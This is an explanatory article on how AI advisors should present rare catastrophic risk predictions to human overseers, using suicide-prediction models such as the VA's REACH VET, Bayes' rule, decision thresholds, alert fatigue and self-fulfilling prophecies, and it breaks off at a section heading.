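# How AI advisors should present rare catastrophic predictions to human overseers

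## Why most warnings of rare events are false alarms

Some AI systems warn people of disasters that are unlikely within a stated time. The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has run one, called REACH VET, since April 2017 (Government Executive, 2025). Once a month, the software uses VA patients' health records to estimate each patient's chance of dying by suicide in the next 30 days, and flags the 0.1% with the highest estimates. A coordinator then notifies a clinician who treats the patient, and asks them to review the patient's care and try to make contact (McCarthy, *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, slides from the VA's suicide prevention office). The clinician decides what to change, if anything. By late 2025 the system had flagged more than 130,000 veterans, according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

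Very few flagged patients die by suicide within the 30 days. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recomputed the scores for five months of 2018 and checked them against death records. In an average month the VA had 6.28 million patients, of whom 179 died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 patients, and 3.4 of them died by suicide. That is one death for roughly every 1,850 flags, and 98.1% of the deaths were among patients the model had not flagged. Still, flagged patients died by suicide at about 19 times the rate of everyone else. These figures describe a version of the model that the VA replaced in June 2025. ORNL's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* lists 61 predictors for the old version and 650 for the new one. But any model that flagged 6,276 patients a month would have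 produced mostly false alarms, because even if it had flagged all 179 who died, about 97% of its flags would have been wrong.

REACH VET is an AI advisor, a system that gives a person a prediction or warning and leaves the decision to them. The clinician is the overseer, the person who receives the prediction and has the authority to act on it, reject it or ask for more information. Hospitals use similar advisors to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, hours ahead. Even when the system is good, most such warnings are false alarms, and people who receive many warnings tend to stop responding. The cause is mostly arithmetic, which takes a few definitions to explain.

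### The basic measures

The base rate is how often the event happens in a given population within a set period, called the time horizon. The time horizon is 30 days for REACH VET and a few hours for a sepsis alert. Most advisors give each case a probability or score and issue a warning when it reaches a set threshold. A warning is a true positive if the event follows and a false positive if it doesn't. A case without a warning is a false negative if the event happens and a true negative if it doesn't. The standard measures are proportions calculated from these four counts, shown here with values derived from Harris and colleagues' figures.

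| Measure | Definition | REACH VET, average month of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all cases in which the event happens within the time horizon | 2.85 per 100,000 |
| Sensitivity | Share of real events that the system flags | 1.9% |
| Specificity | Share of non-events that the system leaves unflagged | 99.9% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged cases in which the event follows within the time horizon | 0.054% |
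| Negative predictive value (NPV) | Share of unflagged cases in which no event follows | 99.997% |
| Number needed to evaluate | Flagged cases to check for each real event found (1 divided by PPV) | about 1,850 |

REACH VET had a very high specificity, 99.9%, but this is little help to the person who gets a warning. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains why. Sensitivity and specificity are conditional on the outcome, which nobody knows yet. PPV and NPV are more useful to an overseer because they are conditional on whether the model gave a warning, which the overseer does know.

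Two further measures apply to the probabilities themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Discrimination is how well a model ranks cases that have the event above cases that do not. It is usually summarized by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the model gives a higher estimate to a randomly chosen case with the event than to a randomly chosen case without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about 2% of the cases it gives a 2% probability have the event.

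A model can discriminate well and still be badly calibrated. Van Calster and colleagues imagine dividing all of a cancer model's probabilities by 100. The ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but a woman at extreme risk would get an estimate low enough to steer her away from the surgery she needed. With rare events, models often overestimate risk instead, because developers tend to train them on samples in which the events are overrepresented. Walsh, Johnson and colleagues (2021), in *Prospective Validation of an Electronic Health Record–Based, Real-Time Suicide Risk Model*, trained their model on 3,250 cases of attempted suicide and 12,695 adults with no such history, then ran it on ordinary hospital visits. In settings that did not screen every patient, 6,517 predictions put the risk of an attempt within 30 days at between 2% and 24%. An attempt followed 29 of them, or 0.45%. Adjusting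 the probabilities to five months of real outcomes improved calibration in the months after that, but it could not improve discrimination because it left the ranking unchanged.

Lowering the threshold for a warning catches more events but raises more false alarms. *Improving risk prediction for target subpopulations* reports on a model of suicidal behaviour in people with multiple sclerosis, where 52 of 7,560 people had the event. With a strict threshold, the model caught 12 of the 52 and raised 375 false alarms. With a loose one, it caught 47 and raised 3,914 false alarms. Between 1% and 3% of warnings were correct at every threshold compared. The right threshold depends on the benefit of a correct warning and the harm from each kind of error, as Seyedsalehi and Fazel (2024) argue, so statistics alone cannot determine it.

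### Bayes' rule

The positive predictive value (PPV) depends on the base rate, the sensitivity and the specificity. The system correctly flags a share of the population equal to base rate × sensitivity. It also flags people who will not have the event, and they make up a share equal to (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity). The PPV is the first share divided by the sum of the two.

In symbols, let E be the event and W a warning. Bayes' rule, the theorem for turning a conditional probability around, gives

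P(E | W) = P(W | E) × P(E) / P(W)

Here P(W | E) is the sensitivity and P(E) is the base rate. Writing *s* for sensitivity, *c* for specificity and *b* for base rate, and spelling out P(W) as the sum of its two parts:

PPV = (*s* × *b*) / [(*s* × *b*) + (1 − *c*) × (1 − *b*)]

When the base rate *b* is tiny, 1 − *b* is nearly 1, so false alarms affect about 1 − *c* of the whole population, where *c* is the system's specificity, regardless of its sensitivity. For a warning to be right more often than wrong, the false alarm rate has to be roughly below the base rate. If an event strikes 1 person in 1,000, the system needs a specificity of at least 99.9%.

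The rule is easier to use with odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance of no event. A warning multiplies the odds by *s* / (1 − *c*), the likelihood ratio. Fanshawe and Fazel (2021) calculated in *The ‘double whammy’ of low prevalence in clinical risk prediction* that raising a probability from 1% to 10% requires a likelihood ratio of 11, raising it to 25% requires 33, and raising it to 50% requires 99. Machine-learning models for suicide and self-harm have likelihood ratios of about 6 to 10, according to the meta-analysis *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*.

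### Pokorny's imagined test

The best-known illustration comes from the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny, who tried to predict suicide among 4,800 patients of a VA hospital in Houston. As Carter and Spittal (2018), in *Suicide Risk Assessment*, retell it, Pokorny took the suicide rate among these patients, 500 per 100,000, and imagined an almost perfect test with 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. Among 10,000 such patients, 50 die by suicide and the test gives these results on average:

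| | Dies by suicide | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 49.5 | 99.5 | 149 |
| Not flagged | 0.5 | 9,850.5 | 9,851 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

Of the 149 warnings expected from the test, 49.5 are correct, which gives a positive predictive value (PPV, the share of warnings that are correct) of 33%. About two of every three warnings are false, even though the test is far better than any that exists.

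The real instruments did much worse. Pokorny's *Prediction of suicide in psychiatric patients* (1983) reported that every method missed many cases and flagged far too many people to be workable. According to *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017), Pokorny judged 803 patients to be at high risk, and 30 of them (3.7%) died by suicide over the next five years, as did 37 of the 3,997 others. Pokorny thought clinicians might tolerate missing half the suicides, but the false positives were a bigger problem.

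A system that never warns anyone would correctly classify 9,950 of the 10,000 patients, an overall accuracy of 99.5%. Pokorny's imagined test catches 99% of suicides but has a lower overall accuracy, 99.0%, because it correctly classifies only 9,900 patients. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor measure of how well a system predicts rare events. A high NPV is no more reassuring, since REACH VET had an NPV of 99.997% while missing 98% of the deaths.

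Daily experience misleads people in the same way. Carter and Spittal describe a clinician who sorts 1,000 patients after hospital treatment for self-harm, sending most home and admitting a few. About 17 will die by suicide within a year. Whatever the clinician decides, the patient survives about 98% of the time, so the clinician can seem skilled even if the sorting is worthless. Similarly, an overseer who dismisses every warning from a system with a PPV of 1% will be right 99 times in 100, and may conclude that dismissing them is good judgement.

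### Why the population and the time horizon matter

A system's PPV depends on the population it is used in, and can fall sharply when the system is used in a different one. *Suicide risk assessment* (Teismann, Janssen and Heering, 2026) quotes a calculation for a test with Pokorny's 99% sensitivity and 99% specificity. The test's PPV is 96% in a group where 20% of people die by suicide, but only 1.3% across the whole United States, with 13 suicides per 100,000 people.

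A shorter time horizon also lowers the base rate, because the event has less time to happen. Teismann and colleagues modelled this for patients who have just left a psychiatric hospital, using published suicide rates and a risk assessment with 56% sensitivity and 79% specificity.

| Time horizon | Base rate | PPV | False alarms per correct warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.48% | 1.28% | about 77 |
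| 3 months | 0.28% | 0.74% | about 135 |
| 1 month | 0.17% | 0.45% | about 220 |
| 1 week | 0.06% | 0.15% | about 660 |
| 1 day | 0.008% | 0.02% | about 4,600 |

This is a problem for clinicians, who mostly need to know about the next few days. The calculation assumes that sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every horizon, and both figures come from studies that followed patients for about five years on average. A system that reads signals that change by the hour, such as blood pressure, could do better at short range than the table suggests, but it would have to do much better to offset a sixtyfold fall in the base rate.

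### What a false alarm is

People use "false alarm" to mean either a warning that no event followed or a warning that was a mistake. For rare events, these are very different. If a well-calibrated advisor assigns each of 100 patients a 2% risk, about 98 of them will be fine, and the warnings about them will not have been mistakes. Some false positives are also people flagged before the event happens. *Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* followed Norwegian adolescents whom a model had flagged although they had not attempted suicide. By a later survey, their risk of a first attempt was 3 to 7 times that of adolescents whom the model had correctly left unflagged, and the ratio was higher for stricter thresholds.

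Specialists disagree about what a low positive predictive value (PPV) implies. Carter and Spittal cite a rule of thumb that a PPV should exceed 80% before clinicians allocate an intervention based on it, with exceptions for interventions that are cheap, effective and harmless. They conclude that sorting patients by suicide risk is too inaccurate to be useful. Fanshawe and Fazel think that learning a patient's risk is 5% to 10%, when the average is 1%, can still help a clinician who also makes their own assessment, for instance by prompting an inexpensive safety plan. Both pairs accept the arithmetic but disagree about what a warning should lead to. A conversation with a patient requires far less certainty than a forced admission to hospital.

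### Two aims that can conflict

The presentation of a rare-event warning should improve the decision, so that more of the people in danger get help without too much wasted effort or harm to the rest. It should also leave the human able to understand, question and refuse the advice. A display can achieve one of these aims and fail at the other, so evidence about wording, displays and alerts has to cover both.

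Some laws also aim to keep the human in charge. *Article 14* (European Commission), the human oversight article of the EU's AI Act, requires that overseers of high-risk systems be able to interpret the output correctly, disregard or override it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it enough. US law takes a similar approach to software that advises health professionals. According to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), a law firm's commentary, such software can be exempt from regulation as a medical device if, among other conditions, professionals can review the basis of a recommendation for themselves and do not rely primarily on it.

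That kind of review takes time, and a doctor with minutes to respond to a sepsis alert can't do much of it. In January 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took the position that software for time-critical decisions might not allow independent review, though the agency did not define "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

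Making a warning more noticeable can also make it harder to weigh calmly. *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) tested two displays in neurology clinics for patients with a predicted risk of at least 2% of attempting suicide within 30 days. Clinicians decided to screen the patient in 42% of visits when a pop-up interrupted them, compared with 4% when they got a passive icon. The researchers found no suicide attempts within 30 days of any of the 596 visits, and the trial was too small to show whether the extra screening prevented any, so it is unknown whether the pop-up improved clinicians' decisions. Each interruption also used up some of the attention they would need for the next warning.

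*The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more accurate systems are harder to supervise because users trust them and become worse at noticing failures. Warnings of rare events create the opposite problem, because people learn to ignore the system after a long run of false alarms. An overseer who accepts or dismisses every warning is no longer making the decision.

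## Decision theory: when a small probability justifies a warning

A warning can be worth acting on even when it is probably a false alarm. How small a probability justifies action depends on how much is lost by acting on a false alarm and how much the action would help if the event were coming. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, combines these two quantities into a threshold probability for acting.

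### The action threshold

Suppose an overseer can take one action, such as phoning a patient. Let *p* be the probability that the event is coming and *C* the cost of acting when it is not. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting when it is, meaning the harm that the action prevents on average minus the cost of the action. Compared with doing nothing, acting gains *B* with probability *p* and loses *C* with probability 1 − *p*, so its average value is

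*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is above zero whenever *p* is greater than the action threshold:

*p*\* = *C* / (*C* + *B*)

If a needless call loses 1 unit and a call to someone in danger gains 200, calling is worthwhile when the probability of danger is above 1/201, or about 0.5%. Suppose 100 patients each have a 1% risk. Calling all of them results, on average, in 99 needless calls, which lose 99 units, and one needed call, which gains 200. The overseer comes out 101 units ahead.

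The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a threshold how much worse someone considers a miss than a false alarm. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) describes a doctor who will biopsy a man for prostate cancer if his risk is above 10%. A 10% risk means odds of 1 to 9, so this doctor considers missing a serious cancer nine times worse than an unnecessary biopsy. A 5% threshold would imply a ratio of 19. For REACH VET, where about 1 flagged patient in 1,850 died within 30 days, contacting everyone on the list makes sense only if reaching a patient who is about to die is worth about 1,850 needless contacts.

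*B*, and therefore the threshold, depends on how well the action works. Vickers and colleagues imagine a drug that cuts the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but gives 1% of the people who take it an equally harmful side effect. The drug is worth taking only for people whose risk of a heart attack is above 10%, because at 10% it prevents heart attacks in 1% of people, the same share it harms. If the drug cut the risk by a fifth, the threshold would fall to 5%. If an action doesn't help people in danger, no probability is high enough to justify it.

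Each possible response therefore has its own threshold. If forcibly admitting a patient to hospital does 100 units of harm when needless and 300 units of good when needed, its threshold is 25%. A patient with a 3% risk should then get the phone call but not the admission. A bare alert doesn't show which responses are justified, because it reports only that the risk has passed a threshold somebody else picked. A calibrated probability is more flexible. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that people can use a model's probabilities to make their own trade-offs even when their weighting of errors differs from the model's.

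### Net benefit

The threshold applies to one case at a time. To judge a whole system, Vickers and Elkin introduced a measure called net benefit in *Decision curve analysis* (2006). It counts the real events that the system flags and subtracts the false alarms, after converting them into the same unit:

Net benefit = sensitivity × base rate − (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate) × *w*

Here *w* is the odds at the action threshold, *p*\* / (1 − *p*\*), which equals *C* / *B*.

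Vickers and colleagues give figures for a hypothetical test in men whose blood results suggest possible prostate cancer. Of every 100 men, 10 have a high-grade cancer. The test has 40% sensitivity and 90% specificity, so it flags 4 of those 10 and also 9 of the other 90. For a doctor with a 10% threshold, *w* is 1/9, so the 9 false alarms offset one true positive. The net benefit is 4 − 1 = 3 per 100 men, which is as good as finding three cancers with no needless biopsies. The net benefit would be different for a doctor with another threshold.

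| Action threshold | Biopsy men the test flags | Biopsy every man | Biopsy nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.5 | 5.3 | 0 |
| 10% | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | 1.75 | −12.5 | 0 |

*Net benefit per 100 men, in true positives.*

Below a threshold of about 7%, biopsying everyone is better than relying on the test, because the test misses six cancers in ten. Catastrophic events usually have very low thresholds, which decision curves, the plots of net benefit against threshold, often leave out. *Integrating Clinical Priorities into the Technical Validation of Machine Learning Classifiers*, a study of screening for opioid misuse, plots its curve from 5% to 50%. An advisor on rare disasters could look excellent over that range and still be worse than always taking precautions at a threshold of 0.5%.

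The standard calculation also credits the system with every event it flags, including those the overseer would have caught anyway. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models*, which concerns end-of-life care, corrects for this by simulating what clinicians would do with and without alerts. Its estimates of benefit are lower because an alert adds nothing when the doctor was already going to act.

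### When attention is scarce

The analysis so far assumes that the overseer responds to the hundredth warning as readily as to the first. Roulston and Smith (2004) drop that assumption in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. They first calculate when Aesop's shepherd boy should have called for help. Six villagers would each lose an hour's work worth $10, and a wolf would take about three sheep worth $200 each. Responding costs the villagers $60 whether or not there is a wolf, so *B* is $540 and the threshold is 60/600, or 10%. If the boy had followed this rule using reliable probabilities, up to 90% of his alarms could have been false, but the villagers in the fable stopped responding after two or three false alarms.

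Roulston and Smith then let compliance fall as the share of false alarms rises, which raises the best threshold for issuing a warning, sometimes steeply. In one case the precaution cost 1% of the potential loss, which would normally make the threshold 1%. Even mild intolerance of false alarms raised it to about 30%, and adopting that threshold cut average costs by more than half, but the forecaster in that case often had high probabilities to report. Where high probabilities were rare and users very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because people responded only to near-certain forecasts and the forecaster hardly ever had one. Most advisors on rare catastrophes are closer to this second situation, so just withholding the weaker warnings may not help them much.

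The harm an extra alert does depends on how many others the overseer receives. Suppose an overseer already receives 100 alerts a month with an average probability of 2%, and *C* and *B* are still 1 and 200. Acting on all of them is worth 2 × 200 − 98 = 302 units. If one more alert lowers the share of these alerts the overseer acts on by half a percentage point, about 1.5 units are lost, which is more than the 1 unit lost by a needless action. The new alert now needs a probability above (1 + 1.5)/201, or about 1.2%, instead of 0.5%. Alert logs from hospitals can help estimate how fast response really falls.

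How much an alert disrupts its recipient also depends on when it arrives and whether it is combined with others. *Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013) describes a system that decides when to interrupt computer users about new email. It estimates how much the user would lose by seeing the message when they next check their inbox, and subtracts the expected loss from interrupting what they seem to be doing now. It sends an alert only if the result is positive. By this logic, a warning about the next four hours can't wait for a clinician's morning review, though one about the next 90 days usually can. Horvitz and colleagues also consider combining several messages into one alert, which would interrupt the user once, though for longer. They note that adding up the messages' individual values can overstate the total if the messages concern the same thing.

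Another approach is to set a limit on false alarms and catch as many real events as possible within it. *Evidence of Absence* (2026) does this for a system that uses sound to warn of hidden hazards on the road. A low error rate can be misleading when a system checks for danger continuously. In this case, allowing false positives in 1% of the time windows led to 58 false alarms per hour of hazard-free driving, and allowing 5% led to 262. These figures are rough because they are extrapolated from about six minutes of hazard-free recordings. The limit should therefore be in alarms per hour or per shift, since that is what the overseer experiences. Even then, it doesn't account for how much is at stake in each alarm.

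#### Ranking cases instead of setting a threshold

An advisor can avoid fixed thresholds by listing cases in order of risk and letting staff work down the list as far as time allows. *Prioritising deteriorating patients using time-to-event analysis* (Blythe, Parsons and colleagues, 2024) describes such a list, developed after junior doctors on night shifts complained of constant alerts that did not help them decide whom to see first. The data covered 150,342 admissions to five Australian hospitals, with 1,016 deaths. The model ranked patients well, with an AUC of 0.96 for death within 24 hours, but it generally overestimated the probabilities, by amounts that varied between hospitals. More than 98% of the probabilities were below 1%. Ranking makes such errors less harmful because only the order matters. It also avoids treating two nearly identical patients differently just because a cutoff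 falls between them.

With a ranked list, nobody has to answer an alert, but doctors still spend time on highly ranked patients who would have been fine. Blythe and colleagues therefore overstate the benefit when they argue that ranking removes the burden of false positives altogether. The list also doesn't show how far down staff should go. The patient at the top may need nothing on a quiet night, and the tenth may need urgent help on a bad one, so staff still need some idea of the absolute risk. Blythe and colleagues acknowledge that a list can't replace alarms for emergencies such as a sudden fall in blood oxygen.

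Lengthening the list involves the same trade-off as lowering a threshold. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* is a study of students at risk of withdrawing from courses. Extending its list from the top 10% to the top 30% raised the share of withdrawals caught from 32% to 63%, but lowered the share of flags that were correct from 83% to 55%.

The basis for the ranking also matters. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) tested five ways of ranking security alerts on eight datasets. Alerts were more likely to be real if they were severe, if many had accumulated close together, or if several different types had appeared at once. Ranking alerts by the rarity of their type did not do significantly better than chance.

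Limited capacity lowers the value of a good model as well. In the prostate example, the test flags 13 men in 100. If the clinic can biopsy only 6 of them and picks at random, the net benefit falls from 3 to about 1.4. Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023), in *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, call the remaining benefit the realized net benefit, and calculate it for a hypothetical intensive care unit with three free beds. Converting surgical beds for the patients at highest risk recovers some of the loss, but makes each false positive more harmful. A hospital can run this calculation before it switches a model on, and may find that extra staff would do more good than a better model.

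### Time horizons

A probability has no clear meaning without a time horizon. If the risk of an event is *r* each day, and the days are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *n* days is 1 − (1 − *r*)ⁿ. For a constant risk of 0.1% a day, this gives:

| Time horizon | Chance of the event |
|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 3.0% |
| 90 days | 8.6% |
| 1 year | 31% |
| 10 years | 97% |

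A reader could easily dismiss the top row and panic at the bottom one, although both describe the same danger. The probability, cost and benefit all have to refer to the same period, so the right row depends on how long the precaution would protect against the danger. With *C* = 1 and *B* = 200, a precaution that works for one day isn't worth taking, because 0.1% is below the 0.5% threshold, but one that works for 30 days at the same cost is well worth taking, because 3% is above it.

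The formula fails when the risk changes over time. Of the patients leaving psychiatric hospitals discussed earlier, 0.06% died by suicide in the first week and 0.48% in the first year. Assuming the first week's rate stayed constant would predict about 3% for the year, roughly six times the actual figure. An advisor should therefore estimate the risk for the period the overseer needs, rather than leave the overseer to convert it from another period.

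Repeated warnings can mislead overseers in a similar way. Suppose an advisor recalculates a patient's 30-day risk every morning for 30 days and reports 3% each time. An overseer who treated these as 30 separate chances would put the total risk at 60%. But the periods overlap and together cover only 59 days. At 0.1% a day, the total risk over those days is 5.7%.

The horizon also affects what counts as an error. Blythe and colleagues point out that a prediction of death within 24 hours counts as a false positive if the patient dies after 25 hours, although the warning was right in every way that matters to the patient. Lengthening the horizon makes such errors less common but can make the warning less useful. *Can a 5-to-90-day Mortality Predictor Perform Consistently Across Time* notes that an index predicting death within ten years may not create any urgency for conversations about end-of-life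 care, while other scores give their predictions too late for a meaningful discussion.

### Why warnings are hard to score afterwards

One outcome is very little evidence of whether a small probability was accurate. If an accurate advisor issues 200 warnings of a 0.5% risk, there is a 37% chance that no event follows any of them. That chance falls to 5% only after about 600 warnings. An overseer who sees a few warnings a month could wait years for enough evidence to judge the advisor, and catastrophes without precedent have no record to check.

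Judging the overseer by the outcome is also unfair. Hullman and colleagues give the example of a doctor who suspects melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, because it is the most likely explanation of a patient's photo. If the patient turns out to have psoriasis, the doctor's belief was still reasonable. Even when psoriasis is more likely, following up as if the patient had melanoma can be the better decision, because missing a melanoma does much more harm.

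#### Predictions that defeat themselves

The larger difficulty is that warnings change what people do. Suppose 1,000 patients each have a 10% risk of a serious complication, and a treatment halves it. A model correctly predicts the 10% risk for all of them, their doctors treat them, and 50 have the complication instead of 100. In the records, the model now appears to have overestimated the risk by a factor of two. If engineers retrain it on these records, it will predict a 5% risk for similar patients. A hospital that treats only patients with a predicted risk above 8% would then stop treating them, and their complication rate would return to 10%.

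van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, study this problem mathematically. They use a simple setting in which patients differ in one yes-or-no characteristic and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one. In this setting, a model can stay well calibrated after its introduction only if it changed nobody's treatment, or changed it only where treatment has no effect. So if a warning system does some good, its original probabilities should stop matching the outcomes.

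Discrimination can get worse for the same reason. When doctors start treating high-risk patients who used to go untreated, and the treatment works, those patients' outcomes become more like everyone else's and the AUC falls. A hospital that monitored only the AUC might withdraw a model that was saving lives. The AUC can also fall because some patients are doing worse. If doctors used to treat everyone and now treat only the high-risk group, low-risk patients have worse outcomes without treatment, which lowers the AUC. To interpret the change, the hospital has to know how doctors treated patients before they had the model.

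#### Predictions that fulfil themselves

A prediction can also help to bring about the outcome it describes. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam and colleagues, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, and reserves treatment for the patients with the best prospects, who have slow-growing tumours. However, fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helped most. They die sooner, as predicted, which widens the survival gap between the two groups and makes the model discriminate between them even better than before.

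Simulations by van Amsterdam and colleagues produced the same pattern without extreme assumptions about treatment, and in some cases the AUC rose by more than 0.1. The danger is greatest when people respond to a bad prediction by giving up on someone. The example could arise in practice because doctors use prognostic scores for small-cell lung cancer to avoid treatment they expect to be futile. Most advisors on rare disasters aim to trigger help, so they are more likely to make their own predictions wrong. But a warning could still do harm if the overseer takes it to mean that the disaster can't be prevented.

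The best way to find out whether an advisor helps is to give it to some randomly chosen caregivers and not others, then compare how the two groups' patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prefer this to comparing outcomes before and after the advisor is introduced, since other policies may have changed in the meantime.

### Stating the risk with and without action

Much of this confusion comes from giving one number for a risk that depends on what the overseer does. The advisor should instead give two, such as a 6% risk of death within 30 days under usual care and a 2% risk with a particular treatment. If *L* is the loss from the event and *C* is the loss from the action itself, whether or not the event occurs, acting is worthwhile when the difference between the two risks exceeds *C* / *L*.

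Reporting the risk both with and without treatment can reverse the order of priority. Imagine that another patient has a 20% risk of death under usual care and 19% with the treatment. A list ranked by risk puts this patient first, but the treatment reduces the other patient's risk four times as much, from 6% to 2%. If giving the treatment is a fiftieth as bad as a death, it is worth giving only to the patient with the 6% risk. Reporting both numbers also makes a heeded warning easier to understand afterwards. Everyone would expect a patient with a 2% risk after treatment to survive, so survival doesn't show that the 6% estimate was wrong.

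The second number is much harder to estimate than the first. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without treatment, and doctors tend to treat patients who are already sicker, so a simple comparison of past cases can make a useful treatment look harmful. Van Amsterdam and colleagues say that developers need either large randomized trials with detailed patient data, or records so complete that no hidden difference between treated and untreated patients could explain the result. According to *When predictions are used to allocate scarce health care resources*, a paper about rationing during Covid-19, reliable estimates are almost impossible to get from non-randomized data. In practice, doctors use the risk of a bad outcome as a stand-in for the benefit of treatment. This is a poor guide for critically ill patients, because some of them are at high risk because nothing will help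 them.

A model trained on past records estimates the risk under whatever care patients received at the time, so it would be wrong to call the first number the risk "without action" if most of those patients were treated. Where evidence for the second number is weak, an advisor can still give the risk under usual care, labeled as such, and separately report what trials have found about the action.

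### What the theory leaves open

Decision theory shows how to calculate the action threshold from *B* and *C*, but not what values to give them. With *C* fixed at 1, the threshold is 4.8% if *B* is 20, and 0.05% if *B* is 2,000. Reasonable people could differ by that much over the value of a precaution, especially when one person bears the burden and another benefits. Vickers and colleagues observe that a man with young children may want a biopsy at a level of risk where an older man would prefer to go without one. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a practical way to choose a threshold for a whole ward. Developers show the clinical team how many alerts each threshold would produce, how many would be correct and how many events they would catch, and the team decides what it can manage.

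For the most extreme events, it may be impossible to estimate *B* even roughly. If someone sets it at a million times the cost of acting, the threshold drops to one in a million, and hardly any model can distinguish a risk of that size from one ten times smaller. Under the formula, almost any warning would then justify acting, however weak its basis.

The theory also doesn't specify how people respond to warnings. Roulston and Smith had to assume a relationship between false alarms and compliance, and they describe the real one as "poorly understood". It may depend on recent experience or on what the neighbours are doing. A forecaster who issues a plain warning is guessing at this relationship and at the costs users face. Roulston and Smith therefore recommend that forecasters who can't justify those guesses give only probabilities and leave the decision to users.

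That advice works only if users understand that an event with a small probability usually won't happen. In the forum post *The Parable of the Boy Who Cried 5% Chance of Wolf*, the villagers run out, find no wolf and conclude that the boy was wrong.

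## Accuracy studies of suicide prediction models

Psychiatrists have argued for decades about whether a suicide warning that is usually wrong can still be useful. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, a 2025 meta-analysis, Matthew Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 studies of machine-learning models, covering 35 million records and 249,000 cases of suicide or self-harm. They concluded that predictions should not decide who gets care. Other researchers accept that most warnings are false alarms but reject that conclusion.

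### How accurate the models are

Spittal and colleagues counted only suicides and hospital-treated self-harm, and left out studies that relied on self-reports. When a study gave results for several thresholds, they used the one that flags the highest-scoring 5% of people. When it gave several time horizons, they used the longest, which favours the models because more events happen in a longer period. Of the 53 studies, 36 were cohort studies, which follow a group of people to see who has the event. The other 17 were case-control studies, which start with people who have had the event and pick others for comparison.

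| Outcome and study design | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Likelihood ratio | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide, cohort | 0.69 | 45% | 95% | 9.9 | 6% |
| Self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 95% | 9.4 | 17% |
| Self-harm, case-control | 0.93 | 82% | 91% | 9.2 | 16% |
| Suicide or self-harm, cohort | 0.80 | 46% | 93% | 6.5 | 9% |

*Pooled results. The PPVs assume one-year base rates of 0.7% for suicide, 2.1% for self-harm and 1.6% for the combined outcome.*

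In the cohort studies, the models missed more than half of the people who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, and 94% of their warnings of suicide were false alarms. These averages are rough, since the 95% interval for the likelihood ratio for suicide runs from 3.8 to 21.9, and Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

A warning multiplies the odds of the event by the likelihood ratio, which is the sensitivity divided by (1 − specificity). Spittal and colleagues used this ratio to estimate how a model would perform in populations with different base rates.

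| Outcome within one year | Base rate | PPV if ratio is 10 | If 20 | If 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suicide in the general population | 0.01% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Suicide after hospital treatment for self-harm | 2% | 17% | 29% | 51% |
| Repeat self-harm after hospital treatment for self-harm | 16% | 66% | 79% | 91% |

The 17% follows from a base rate of 2% and a warning with a likelihood ratio of 10. A 2% base rate is odds of 2 to 98, or 0.0204. The warning raises the odds to 0.204, which is a probability of 0.204 / 1.204, or 17%. Patient counts give the same result. If 20 of 1,000 patients will die by suicide within a year, a model with 50% sensitivity and 95% specificity flags 10 of those 20 and 49 of the other 980. Of the 59 flagged patients, 10 die by suicide, which is 17%. The other 10 deaths are among the 941 unflagged patients.

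The 66% is much higher, but it applies to repeat self-harm, which is far more common than suicide, and it covers a whole year. Over a shorter period the PPV is lower, because fewer people harm themselves. After people leave a psychiatric hospital, 6.5% harm themselves within a year but only 2.1% within four weeks. Even with a likelihood ratio of 20, twice what the studies found, the PPV would fall from 58% for the year to 30% for the four weeks.

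Raising the likelihood ratio is hard because it usually requires a specificity of at least 97%, and a threshold that strict misses most cases. *Machine Learning Model for Predicting Suicide Risks* (2026) describes a newer model for patients with post-traumatic stress disorder who received opioids. Over three months, the model's sensitivity of 69% and specificity of 88% gave a likelihood ratio of only 5.6. Its PPV was fairly high, at 18%, because nearly 4% of these patients had a suicide-related event.

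### Why case-control studies inflate the PPV

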